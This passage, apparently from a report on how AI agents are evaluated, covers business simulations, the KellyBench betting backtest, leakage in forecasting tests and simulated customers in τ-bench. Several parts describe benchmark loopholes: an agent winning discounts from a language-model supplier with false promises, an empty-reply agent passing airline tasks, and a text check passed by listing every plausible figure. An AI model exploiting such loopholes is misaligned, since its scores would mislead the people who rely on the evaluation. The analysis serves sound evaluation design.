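Chance matters more when many models are compared. Suppose all 16 had a 50% chance of bankruptcy in each run. On average, two would survive all three runs, two would go bankrupt every time and twelve would have mixed results. In fact, three survived every run, four went bankrupt every time and nine had mixed results. The bankruptcy counts alone therefore barely distinguish the models. How long the models lasted does show some differences, since Grok 4.20 never got beyond day 59 while several others regularly lasted all 500 days.

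These results all come from a single market, seed 42, which may contain an early boom that rewards heavy spending, or a rival's launch just as most agents run short of cash. Testing more seeds would be expensive, since the best run of Claude Fable 5 alone cost $265 in model fees.

### Looking inside the simulation

Because the designers know the hidden facts, they can check whether an agent found them. In CEO-BENCH, each advertising channel works better for some customer groups than for others. Choosing channels at random would put 20% of the spending for a group into its best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse. The agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and the two Claude models made much smaller errors during the first month. These measures are less sensitive to luck than final cash, since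 an agent can identify the best channel and still go bankrupt when a rival launches a better product. However, they cover only five models, which is too few to establish that finding hidden information leads to success.

A third measure counts how often agents write "if" in their notes, as a sign that they plan for different possibilities. The two Claude models used the word more often. This is weak evidence, because an agent may write down a contingency plan and not follow it, and some models may write longer sentences.

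Simulations also allow ablations, in which the tester changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. When the designers removed the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, so much of the difficulty came from competition. In another experiment, they cut the run to 50 days and told the agents, and none of the models tested finished above $1 million. This might mean that agents struggle even with short-term goals, as the designers conclude, but 50 days may be too short for much investment to pay off. In the 500-day test, Claude Fable 5's best run fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. Running the rule-based program for 50 days would help separate the two explanations.

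### Fixed rules or simulated characters

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, is a simpler business simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, choose products, restock and sell to simulated customers whose purchases are partly random. Andon Labs also has a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run rival machines. In Vending-Bench 2, each run lasts 365 days and starts with $500. Claude Fable 5 finished with an average of about $5,700 across five runs, according to the leaderboard figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found good suppliers and products. In CEO-BENCH, by contrast, an agent may have to lose money for weeks before an investment pays back, so protecting its cash is often the wrong policy.

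The two tests also differ in how they simulate people. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers. According to The Decoder, CEO-BENCH objects that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. Suppose the agent writes that it will soon run 500 machines and needs half-price crisps to get started. A real wholesaler would ask for evidence or a deposit. A language model that tends to go along with a confident story might agree to the discount, and nothing in the simulation penalizes the agent when the other machines never appear. The agent's profit would then partly measure its skill at persuading a language model. Replacing the supplier's model could also change the scores, even if the agents stayed the same.

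For this reason, CEO-BENCH uses explicit formulas for almost everything that customers do. For example, a large client has a hidden maximum price that depends on its budget and the product's quality. Suppose that maximum is $100 per seat, the client first offers 60% of it, and the remaining gap halves each round. Its offers are then $60, $80 and $90, regardless of how the agent argues. If the agent holds out for too many rounds, the client stops responding. This gives the tester a clear measure of how well the agent balances a better price against the risk of losing the deal.

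It also leaves out most of what happens in a real negotiation. In these formulas, a rude agent gets the same offers as a polite one, and lying about what the product can do neither helps nor hurts the agent. A client can't take offence, ask for a favor in return or warn a friend at another firm about something the agent said. The word-of-mouth rule spreads bad reputations for poor quality and high prices, but not for broken promises. The product is represented by a single number for quality, and the designers left out legal compliance, security and fundraising. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would treat people decently while making money, which was the concern in the case of the burst water main.

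The best choice depends on what the tester wants to measure. Fixed rules suit a test of pricing and cash management, where the tester needs to know that a higher profit came from better decisions. A test of negotiation or customer service needs counterparties that respond to what the agent writes. A test can also combine the two. CEO-BENCH lets the agent post on a simulated social network, where each customer group's reaction gets a score from −1 to 1. The score changes the flow of new customers only within fixed limits, so one post that happens to score well can't make the company succeed by itself. A designer could treat a supplier in the same way, with a language model writing its messages and ordinary code storing its costs and rejecting any price below them. This would prevent the half-price crisps, but the supplier still wouldn't punish a broken promise unless someone wrote a rule for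 that.

### Comparing agents with people

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with expert human players in a game about running an amusement park. The park is a 20-by-20 grid. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or changing a price, and guests then spend the day in the park. Guests have hidden levels of hunger, thirst and energy, and their choices are partly random. The aim is to make the park as valuable as possible in 50 days on the easy setting or 100 days on the medium one. On medium, the player also has to research better rides and staff before using them.

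The experts did 11.4 times as well as the AI systems on the easy setting and 15.3 times as well on medium. The best AI park was worth 8.8% of what the study calls the human upper bound. The gap was wider on medium, which demands more planning, but medium also adds new rules, so the length of the game may not be the only reason.

Part of the gap may come from the harness, which gave each language model only its last five states and actions to keep the text short enough. A person who remembers that the food stall ran out of stock three weeks ago has an advantage unrelated to judgment. Language models are also often weak at spatial reasoning, and layout matters a great deal because guests dislike long walks and prefer rides near water. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have come out since. The result is best read as evidence that the game was quite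 winnable for people, which CEO-BENCH has not shown about its market. Vending-Bench has a human result, but it comes from a single participant, and language models have already beaten it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also gave agents 100 days of practice in a sandbox, where they could grant themselves money, unlock rides and undo actions. An agent could, for instance, build the same ride in two places and see which one attracted more guests. It could then take notes to use in the real game. The models still failed to learn how the park worked. This finding is more specific than a low score, because a manager who can't learn from experiments with free money and an undo button will probably do no better when experiments spend the park's own money.

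*FM-Bench* (2026), a more recent test, supports the same conclusion. It put 15 models in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years, gave them 26 tools, and scored them by fixed rules instead of using a language-model judge. None of the models learned the hidden market prices, despite repeated feedback on them. The simulation has no random events, so bad luck is not an obvious explanation. Larger and more expensive models did not reliably do better, but how an agent managed the club and how carefully it used its memory did predict success.

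MAPs also measures the effect of luck. The researchers replayed the same sequence of actions ten times and recorded how much the park's revenue, cash and final value varied. Since the actions were identical, any variation came from the guests.

### Unreliable signals and changing rules

A business simulation combines so many difficulties that it can be hard to tell which one made an agent fail. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used a much smaller world, the grid game in which the models' ranking changed with the size of the board. The player has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, and some of the symbols it sees are wrong. Moves sometimes fail. Conditions change every 25 steps, the player may jump to another part of the board every 50 steps, and how much energy its actions use or how reliably they work changes every 100 steps.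 The player can use energy to look further or to reveal hidden squares.

All five models won less often on the largest board than on the smallest. GPT-5.2's win rate fell from 48% to 26%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 48% to 32%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 50% to 38% and GPT-5 mini's from 34% to 30%. Qwen3, which the researchers ran without step-by-step reasoning, won one game in 50 on the smallest board and none on the other two. With 50 games per board, the drop for GPT-5.2 is probably real, while the drop for GPT-5 mini could easily be due to chance.

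The smallest board is six squares wide, but its outer ring is wall, so only 16 squares are playable. A player near the middle can see all of them. The best model still lost half its games on this board, so a narrow view can't fully explain the losses. Some of the losses were probably unavoidable. The standard board has only two loose keys, and the player has to get the third from a hidden square or from one of two special tiles with undisclosed rules. Each tile produces a key half the time if the player has plenty of energy, so there is a one-in-four chance that both fail. Even a perfect player then loses unless a hidden square contains a key.

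GPT-5 mini averaged the fewest steps per win, which the researchers take as a sign that it aimed for efficiency without being told to. But a model that wins only easy games will look efficient for that reason alone, and GPT-5 mini won only 22% of its games on the middle-sized board. Comparing the models on boards that all of them solved would be fairer.

The stronger models gathered most of their information in the first few steps and then mainly moved around. Conditions changed every 25 steps, so this approach made less sense than it would in a stable world. In CEO-BENCH, Claude Opus 4.8 similarly tried many strategies early in its best run, then became passive once it had built up some cash. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans and finished with about five times as much cash. These are single runs, so they only suggest that continued exploration helps when the market keeps changing.

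Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested one difficulty at a time, with the others turned off, to see which affected each model most. This is easy to do in a small simulation, but they ran only five games for each setting. A single lucky win raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the results can't rank the difficulties with any confidence.

### The designer writes the rules

Every result from a simulation depends on rules that somebody wrote. In the earlier example, 10% of customers cancelled when the price rose from $25 to $30, so revenue went up in the first month. It would have gone down if more than one in six had cancelled. The designer chooses the cancellation rate, and that choice can determine whether a bold pricing agent beats a cautious one.

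CEO-BENCH takes some of its rules from published research. Its rule that customers demand higher quality at higher prices comes from a 1978 economic model, and its rule for satisfaction comes from a 1980 study of how people compare a product with their expectations. These theories make the direction of an effect plausible but don't give its size, such as how many customers of a particular company would leave after a $5 price increase. Ablations have the same limit. Removing the rival helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal, which shows how much rivals matter in NovaMind's market but not in any real software company's.

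A tester can deal with part of this by varying the rules as well as the seed. If one agent beats another whether 5%, 10% or 25% of customers leave after a price rise, the result doesn't depend on which of those figures is right. If the ranking changes, the choice of agent depends on how many real customers would leave. The owner of the coffee shop could then estimate that from past price changes or a small trial before choosing an agent.

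Varying the numbers in a simulation doesn't add events that its designer never thought of. Real customers facing a price increase might organize a boycott or buy a year's supply the day before. An agent in CEO-BENCH can't cause either of these, because the simulated customers can only accept a plan, switch to another, complain or cancel.

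## Past and upcoming real events

The designer of a simulated market has to guess how many customers would leave after a price rise. Tests built on real events avoid such guesses by using actual outcomes. Some of these tests are backtests, which replay recorded events. In live tests, the agent forecasts or bets on things that haven't happened yet, and the tester waits for the outcome.

### One matchday in KellyBench

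KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues, is a backtest in which an agent bets on the English Premier League's 2023–24 football season. The agent starts with £220 and has match results back to 1993, bookmakers' odds back to 2002 and player statistics back to 2008. It can write and run programs but can't use the internet. Each of the season's 120 matchdays follows the same steps.

The first matchday, 11 August 2023, had only one match, between newly promoted Burnley and the champions, Manchester City. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began by looking up the odds. Burnley were at 8.0, so a winning £1 bet would return £8, including the stake. The draw was at 5.5 and City at 1.33. A bet breaks even when its chance of winning is 1 divided by the odds, which is 12.5% for Burnley, 18.2% for the draw and 75.2% for City. These add up to 105.9%, and the extra 5.9% is the bookmaker's margin.

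The agent then ran a prediction program it had written and fitted to ten seasons of matches. The program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance, the draw 26.9% and City 33.0%. If those figures were right, the odds on Burnley and the draw were far too generous. The agent staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on the match having fewer than three goals.

City won 3–0. All three bets lost, and the bankroll fell to £192. The environment then released the result and the player statistics, which the agent could use to improve its program before the next day's matches. In this run, the agent worked out that the program relied too heavily on home advantage and rebuilt it to account for the bookmakers' odds. The agent finished the season with about £219.

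### How much to stake

The agent chose its stakes with the Kelly formula, which gives the share of the bankroll that makes money grow fastest in the long run:

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on a winning £1 bet, or the decimal odds minus 1. For the Burnley bet, r was 7 and the agent's p was 0.401, so f was (2.807 − 0.599)/7, or 31.5%, which would have meant a stake of £69. The agent staked a quarter of that, £17, as a common precaution. If p had been the break-even 12.5%, the formula would have given a stake of zero, so the whole bet depended on the agent's own estimate of p.

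Overestimating p can ruin a bettor even when the bets are good ones. Suppose every bet in a long series has decimal odds of 3.0 and a true 35% chance of winning. Each £1 staked returns £1.05 on average. The correct Kelly stake is 2.5% of the bankroll, but a bettor who believes the chance is 45% will stake 17.5%. These are the median results of 100 such bets, starting from £100:

| How the bettor sets the stake | Share staked on each bet | Median final sum |
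|---|---|---|
| Kelly formula with the true 35% | 2.5% | £106 |
| Kelly formula with the mistaken 45% | 17.5% | £14 |
| A quarter of the mistaken stake | 4.4% | £103 |

With a fixed stake, one win and two losses at these odds would cancel out. If the bettor stakes 17.5% of the current bankroll each time, the same three results turn £100 into £92, in any order. Growth is fastest at the Kelly stake and falls to zero at roughly twice that, and this bettor stakes seven times the Kelly stake. Staking a quarter of what the formula recommends gives up some growth when the estimate is right, but protects the bettor when it is wrong.

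KellyBench's reward follows the same logic. After each matchday, the agent receives log(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ), where Wₜ and Wₜ₊₁ are the bankroll before and after that day's bets. For the first matchday above, the reward was log(192/220), or −0.136 with natural logarithms. The daily rewards add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the initial one, because the intermediate bankrolls cancel. Halving the bankroll and then doubling it therefore gives a total reward of zero. Losing 90% lowers the total by 2.30, while gaining 90% raises it by only 0.64, so an agent that maximizes its average reward has good reason to avoid huge bets.

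### Do the losses show poor judgement?

Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. Experts from betting funds helped them write a 52-point rubric for judging the quality of each strategy. A strategy earns points, for example, for staking only part of the Kelly amount, treating newly promoted teams differently and allowing for patterns that appear by chance.

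| Bettor | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |
| Human betting analyst | +5.1% | one attempt | one attempt | 73.1% |

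The smaller losses are weak evidence that the models lack judgement. The bookmakers' margin averages about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill who staked 2% of the bankroll on each of 200 bets would lose about 18% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 placed about 200 bets per run and lost 11%. Premier League odds are also among the hardest to beat, and these were the final odds before kickoff, which can reflect late injury news that the agents didn't have. The human analyst's profit could easily be luck, since the same 39 bets would lose money 38% of the time by the analyst's own probabilities.

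The agent must bet on every matchday, but if it can't beat the bookmaker, it can protect its bankroll by betting a penny each time. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its program was slightly less accurate than the bookmakers, and it bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. In most other runs, the agents kept betting larger sums without an edge, which is better evidence of poor judgement than the size of their losses.

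The instructions may explain part of it, though. Grady and colleagues told the agents to maximize long-run growth and follow a rules-based strategy instead of intuition, and threatened to eliminate the bankroll of any agent that didn't. That gave the agents a reason not to use their common sense. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its program's assessment of Burnley was implausible but followed the program anyway, because that was the approach it had adopted.

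Other failures had little to do with luck, the margin or the threat, and in many of them the agents worked out what to do but didn't do it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function but never used it, and a garbled command later put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three notes to itself correctly attributing its losses to overrating home teams and assuming a fixed rate of draws, but it never changed the program. In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent declared the season over with matches still to play.

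When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric in advance, its rubric score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. This suggests it could carry out a better method than the one it chose, although the comparison rests on three runs over one season. The rubric is biased toward elaborate strategies, so an agent that bet a penny on every matchday would probably score very low despite keeping almost all its money. All five models now have successors, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

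### How the future leaks into a backtest

In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that City had beaten Burnley 3–0. It wrote that this result suggested betting on City, but that it should rely on its program instead. The season had ended before the training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) of every model in the test. This is an example of *temporal leakage*, in which information from after the decision date reaches the agent.

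GPT-5.4 wrote out what it remembered, but leakage can be much harder to spot. The 2023–24 season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and unusually few draws. Programs that predict football results normally include an adjustment that makes draws more likely. An agent that remembered the season as high-scoring could leave out the adjustment and give a valid statistical reason. Grady and colleagues found no sign of this, and argue that agents making good use of their memory would not have lost so much money. That argument is fair for agents that lose, but it would not help to interpret a profit, and they plan a live version of the test for when models start to do well.

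*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to measure leakage from training data. A question such as whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 is open to leakage only if its answer came out before the model's training cutoff. Leakage is the average amount by which the backtest understates the error the model would have made with only legitimate information. Suppose a model's average Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) is 0.12 on questions answered before its cutoff and 0.20 on later questions that human forecasters found equally hard. Leakage would then be about 0.08, provided the two sets of questions are otherwise alike.

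Agents that search the web can find the answer even if their training data doesn't contain it. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) shows that this filter works badly. On Google, searches for 71% of 393 questions returned at least one page with important later information, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. The rates for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Some pages had the wrong date, and others were old pages with later updates or links to newer stories. Forecasts based on leak-free pages had an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. With pages that leaked heavily, the score was 0.10, so a tester who trusted the filter would have overestimated the forecaster's ability.

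A search limited to old pages can still reveal later events, even if the pages don't mention them, because the search engine ranks them using later knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. One result explained how the US Electoral College works, which is connected to that date only because of the events at the Capitol in 2021.

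The choice of questions can also leak answers if the agent knows it is in a backtest. A tester who writes questions from later news reports tends to ask about things that turned out to matter. For example, a backtest set in early 2019 might ask whether a new virus will close Britain's schools within 18 months. Hardly anyone would have asked that at the time, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Similarly, if a backtest run in 2026 asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, the agent can infer that the answer is yes, because the tester needs questions with known answers and nobody could know yet that the answer is no.

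Agents make similar mistakes in their own work. In one KellyBench run, Claude Opus 4.6 tested its program on past matches before the season began and found a return of 9,858%. The program had already learned from those same matches. Cautious stakes limited the damage, and this was the model's most profitable run.

### Pastcasting

*Pastcasting* means forecasting past events as if they had not happened yet. Grady and colleagues mention two projects that support it. Bench to the Future is a repeatable test for forecasting agents, and OpenForecaster uses an offline collection of news to reduce leakage. Unlike the live web, a stored collection can't pick up later edits, and it gives every agent the same pages.

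A tester who uses live search needs several defences against leaked answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) restricts the search engine to pages from before the forecast date, has a language model check the remaining pages for leaks, applies the same date limit to the agent's other tools, and blocks the websites that publish the answers. The leak check is necessary because a page can keep its old date after somebody updates it.

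None of this removes what the model learned in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tries to detect such knowledge by splitting the agent's written explanation into single claims and checking when each became known. If the forecast is set in March and the explanation relies on a figure published in June, that claim is a leak. This works only if the agent writes down what it used, and an agent that remembers the result may give an explanation with no suspicious claims. The safest choice is a model whose training cutoff comes before the events, but a newly released model may leave only a few months of usable history, which must provide enough questions to average out luck.

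### Asking about the future

A live test avoids these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test using only questions that are still open when forecasts are submitted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a new round starts every two weeks. Half of the 500 questions in a round are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether US health officials would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The two halves count equally toward the final score.

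Other live tests differ mainly in what they score. Grady and colleagues describe FutureX as a large test with daily updates, and Prophet Arena as one that scores accuracy, calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time) and economic value. Live trading tests, such as AI-Trader and LiveTradeBench, score what agents do with their forecasts. AI-Trader covers US shares and cryptocurrencies.

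In the original ForecastBench results, language models did worse than *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the institute that runs the test published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, is a system of several models that breaks a question into parts, searches for evidence and combines the forecasts. It scored slightly better than the superforecasters on market questions, and a test for a difference in overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. A p-value that high means the data show no clear difference, but there may still be one that would take more questions to detect.

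Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone, while the AI systems have kept improving. It adds that teams of forecasters who discuss and update their views do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

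Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. Entrants in ForecastBench's main contest see each market question's price as it stood ten days before the forecast is due. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that an entrant who repeated that price would score 70.9 on the published scale, where always saying 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI 76.6. The institute's own test runs of plain language models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have scored higher. Of 527 entries, 442 were clearly worse than the price. None was clearly better after a correction for the number of entries tested, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters came close. A high score on these questions may therefore reflect the accuracy of the market price more than the agent's skill.

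The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human results because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

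Bots have also started to win open contests. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. But the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the Cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

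The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The evidence is weaker for forecasts over several years, because good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

### Why a live test happens only once

Suppose a tester gives an agent a better search tool in October and wants to know whether it would have improved the summer's forecasts. The answers are on the web by then, so rerunning the agent on the same questions would be a backtest, with the risk of leakage. To avoid that risk, the tester has to run the old and new versions side by side on new questions and wait for the outcomes. Saving every page the agents read would let other people repeat the test later as pastcasting, using models whose training stopped before the events.

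Scores from different dates are also hard to compare, because the questions change. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts, made in 2024, had not changed. The published scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. Comparing an agent's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore have underrated the agent.

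In a live trading test, one market period is one sample, however many trades the agents make. If ten agents trade US shares for three months while technology shares rise by 20%, the agents that hold the most technology shares will lead, even if they bought them for bad reasons. Repeating the test over the same months would not correct for this. If an agent's quarterly return, relative to the market's, has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a true advantage of 2 points a quarter would take about 30 years to detect reliably. At a minimum, the tester should compare each agent's return with the return from buying and holding the whole market.

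The most impressive results are often unrepresentative. Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user of the same system would earn. Preseen's bot did not reach the top five in the Metaculus Cup.

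### From a good forecast to a good decision

An agent can forecast better than the bookmaker and still lose money. Suppose it bets on 100 football matches. In 99 of them, the home side has a 50% chance of winning. The agent estimates this chance exactly, while the bookmaker estimates 47%. In the last match, the home side has a 12% chance. The bookmaker's estimate is correct, but the agent's is 40%, much like Claude Opus 4.6's estimate for Burnley. The agent has the better average Brier score over the 100 matches because the bookmaker's 99 small errors add up to more than the agent's single large one.

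The agent uses the Kelly formula to turn these forecasts into stakes. With a 5% margin in the odds, it stakes about 1.3% of its bankroll on each of the 99 matches it judges correctly, and it can expect those bets to add less than 1% to its bankroll in total. On the match it misjudges, at odds of 8.0, it stakes 31%. That bet loses 88% of the time, typically leaving the agent about 31% poorer overall. A forecasting score counts every question equally, but a bettor stakes most where it disagrees most with the market, which is also where it is most likely to be wrong. The agent would avoid much of this loss if it started from the bookmaker's estimate and moved only part of the way toward its own.

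Some agents also fail to act on the forecasts they make. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for logging agents' reasoning, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup through Polymarket. It reports that 68% of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own stated probabilities. All 56 bet on the same tournament, however, so a few surprising results could have changed that figure a lot. In 24% of bets, agents bet against the outcome they thought most likely, which the company counts as acting against their own reasoning. Such bets can be sensible, since an agent that gives an outsider a 20% chance should bet on it at odds of 8.0, even though it expects the bet to lose.

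Business decisions usually need a different kind of forecast, such as what would happen to the coffee shop's sales if the owner raised the price. Suppose the owner has always raised prices in the tourist season, so the records show high prices and high sales together. An agent that learned this pattern would forecast sales accurately while the owner kept the habit. But if it used the pattern to set prices, it might raise them in February and lose the shop's regulars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Controlled trials can measure a price's effect on sales directly.

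Replaying real events works for football because the agent's actions barely change them. Claude Opus 4.6's £17 bet had no effect on whether Burnley scored, so the recorded result stayed valid and other agents could be tested on the same match. Even in betting, this is only approximately true. Bill Benter, who used computers to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, had to limit his stakes because large bets moved the odds against him. KellyBench, by contrast, lets an agent stake its whole bankroll at the listed price. Replay doesn't work for the coffee shop, because the agent's decisions affect what customers do. A record of a week's sales at £8 a bag doesn't show how many bags would have sold at £8.60, and live forecasts of other people's events can't show how a regular customer would react to a third price rise in one year.

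## Simulated customers compared with real people

To learn how a customer would react to a price rise or a refused refund, a tester needs someone to respond to the agent. Hiring people to talk to every new version is slow and expensive, so testers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, much as one plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench. The results apply to real customers only if the model behaves enough like them. In 2026, two research groups checked this by having people take the simulator's place.

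### How τ-bench works

Both groups started from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see.

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In her instructions, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent has to work out both savings, tell her and process the return.

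When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database shows that return and no other change, and whether the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The conversation can take any course and nobody has to grade it, but each task must have a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones agents usually failed to look for ambiguous instructions.

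The simulated customer phrases its requests differently each time, so repeated runs show how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs about 2% of the time, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

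A later audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that an agent that only sends empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks. It passes because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, about 35%. Testing a do-nothing agent as a baseline would have exposed this fault before anyone published a score.

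The text check is also weak, because it only looks for the right figures somewhere in the agent's messages. An agent could pass it by listing every plausible sum, or by writing that Mei would *not* save $54.04. Zhu and colleagues recommend that test designers guard against both. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can pass the test even if it breaks the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer confirms it.

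### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 paid participants in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. GPT-5.2 served these participants and then 31 simulators on the same tasks, so any faulty tasks were present on both sides of the comparison.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

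In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The conversation took eight turns when a human participant played the customer and three when GPT-4o did. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When that didn't work, the participant tried a username with the same postcode, and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. GPT-4o wrote in complete sentences. It explained that it didn't remember the order number, then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the agent.

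In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice without explaining. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and suggested adding bags to another booking in the meantime.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the differences, but the counts show the same differences. Of the participants' messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite words such as "please" appeared in 15% of the participants' messages and 49% of GPT-4o's.

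### What the index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of them concern behavior: style, the amount and timing of information, requests for clarification, and reactions such as frustration or a change of plan. Each averages several simple counts. If a behavior appears in a share M of the simulator's messages and a share H of people's, its score is

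200 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o therefore scores 48 for politeness (200 × 15.3/64.3) and 7 for short messages (200 × 1/30).

The fifth comparison measures the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. They call this average the calibration error, and the score is 100 minus the error in percentage points. The sixth compares ratings of the agent from a survey that both people and simulators filled in. The index is the plain average of all six scores.

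| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

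The row for people shows how well three separate groups of participants agreed with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of any simulator, although its style score is about half that of people.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of the 31 simulators, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to those with people as the rates for different groups of participants were to each other. It might be the best simulator for predicting how often the agent will succeed, but it is a poor choice for testing how the agent copes with curt, impatient messages.

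The behavioral scores also compare group averages. If every simulated customer is mildly polite, the average can match that of a population in which a few people are very polite and most are not. The reaction score counts words of frustration in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

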